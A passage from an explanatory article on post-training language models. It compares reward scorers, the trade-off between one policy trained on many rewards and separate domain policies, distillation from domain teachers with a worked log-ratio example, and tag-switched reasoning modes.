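Slow scorers can also hold up training. Yang and colleagues needed 427 seconds on 384 processor cores to test one batch of 2,048 programs. If a batch mixes such programs with short answers that a checker can mark instantly, the whole batch may have to wait for the programs to finish. Training one domain at a time avoids this. Generative scorers can be slow too, and *AgentOmnia* identifies them as a main limit on training speed.

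Combining a general scorer with specific checks may be better than choosing between them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses the same language model to compare several scoring methods on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a scorer can identify the best response. An overall judgement scored 80.0, rubrics written for each prompt scored 77.0, and the two together scored 84.7. Adding programs that check explicit requirements raised this to 85.1. The overall judgement can reward qualities that the rubric leaves out, while the rubric covers requirements that an overall judgement can easily miss.

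### Several rewards or several policies?

Developers can use several rewards to train a single policy, as Hunyuan-A13B's did with more than 30 scoring services. They then need to match tasks to scorers only during training. Afterwards the policy runs without a scorer and has to infer from the prompt whether the user wants a history or a story. Training on one task can also change how the policy performs another, even when the scorers separate the tasks well.

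Separate policies avoid that interference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes experiments with one policy each for medicine, writing, dialogue and science. Training the writing policy to invent freely can't affect the science policy's answers. But a chatbot using such policies would need a router to choose one for each request, and a wrong choice would give the user an answer from the wrong policy. A request for a novel with a factual author's note would need two policies or one that could do both jobs.

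Yang and colleagues used several policies temporarily and then combined them. They chose three saved versions of their model as teachers, one each for mathematics, everyday requests and a group of other tasks. The final policy, or student, wrote a response to each prompt, and the teacher for that domain supplied feedback on every token:

feedback = log( teacher's probability / student's probability )

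Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%. The feedback is log 4, or about 1.39, so training makes that token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the feedback is about −0.69 and training makes it less likely. Feedback from every teacher has the same form, so their reward scales don't matter at this stage, but each prompt still needs the right teacher.

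Training with the teachers was faster than further training with the general reward model. Starting from the same model, 52 steps with the teachers raised the creative writing score on ArenaHard from 40.6 to 71.0, while the general reward model took 160 steps to reach 71.2. The best mathematics teacher was the version from before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that some of the later rewards had made the model worse at mathematics.

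One policy can also learn two styles of response with little loss if the prompt specifies which one. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model that either reasons at length or answers immediately, depending on a tag in the user's message. It scored 80.1 on AIME 2025 in its reasoning mode, compared with 81.4 for a model of the same size that always reasons. However, the tag means the model doesn't have to guess which style to use, and people who ask about Kaldi don't add a tag to say whether they want history or legend.
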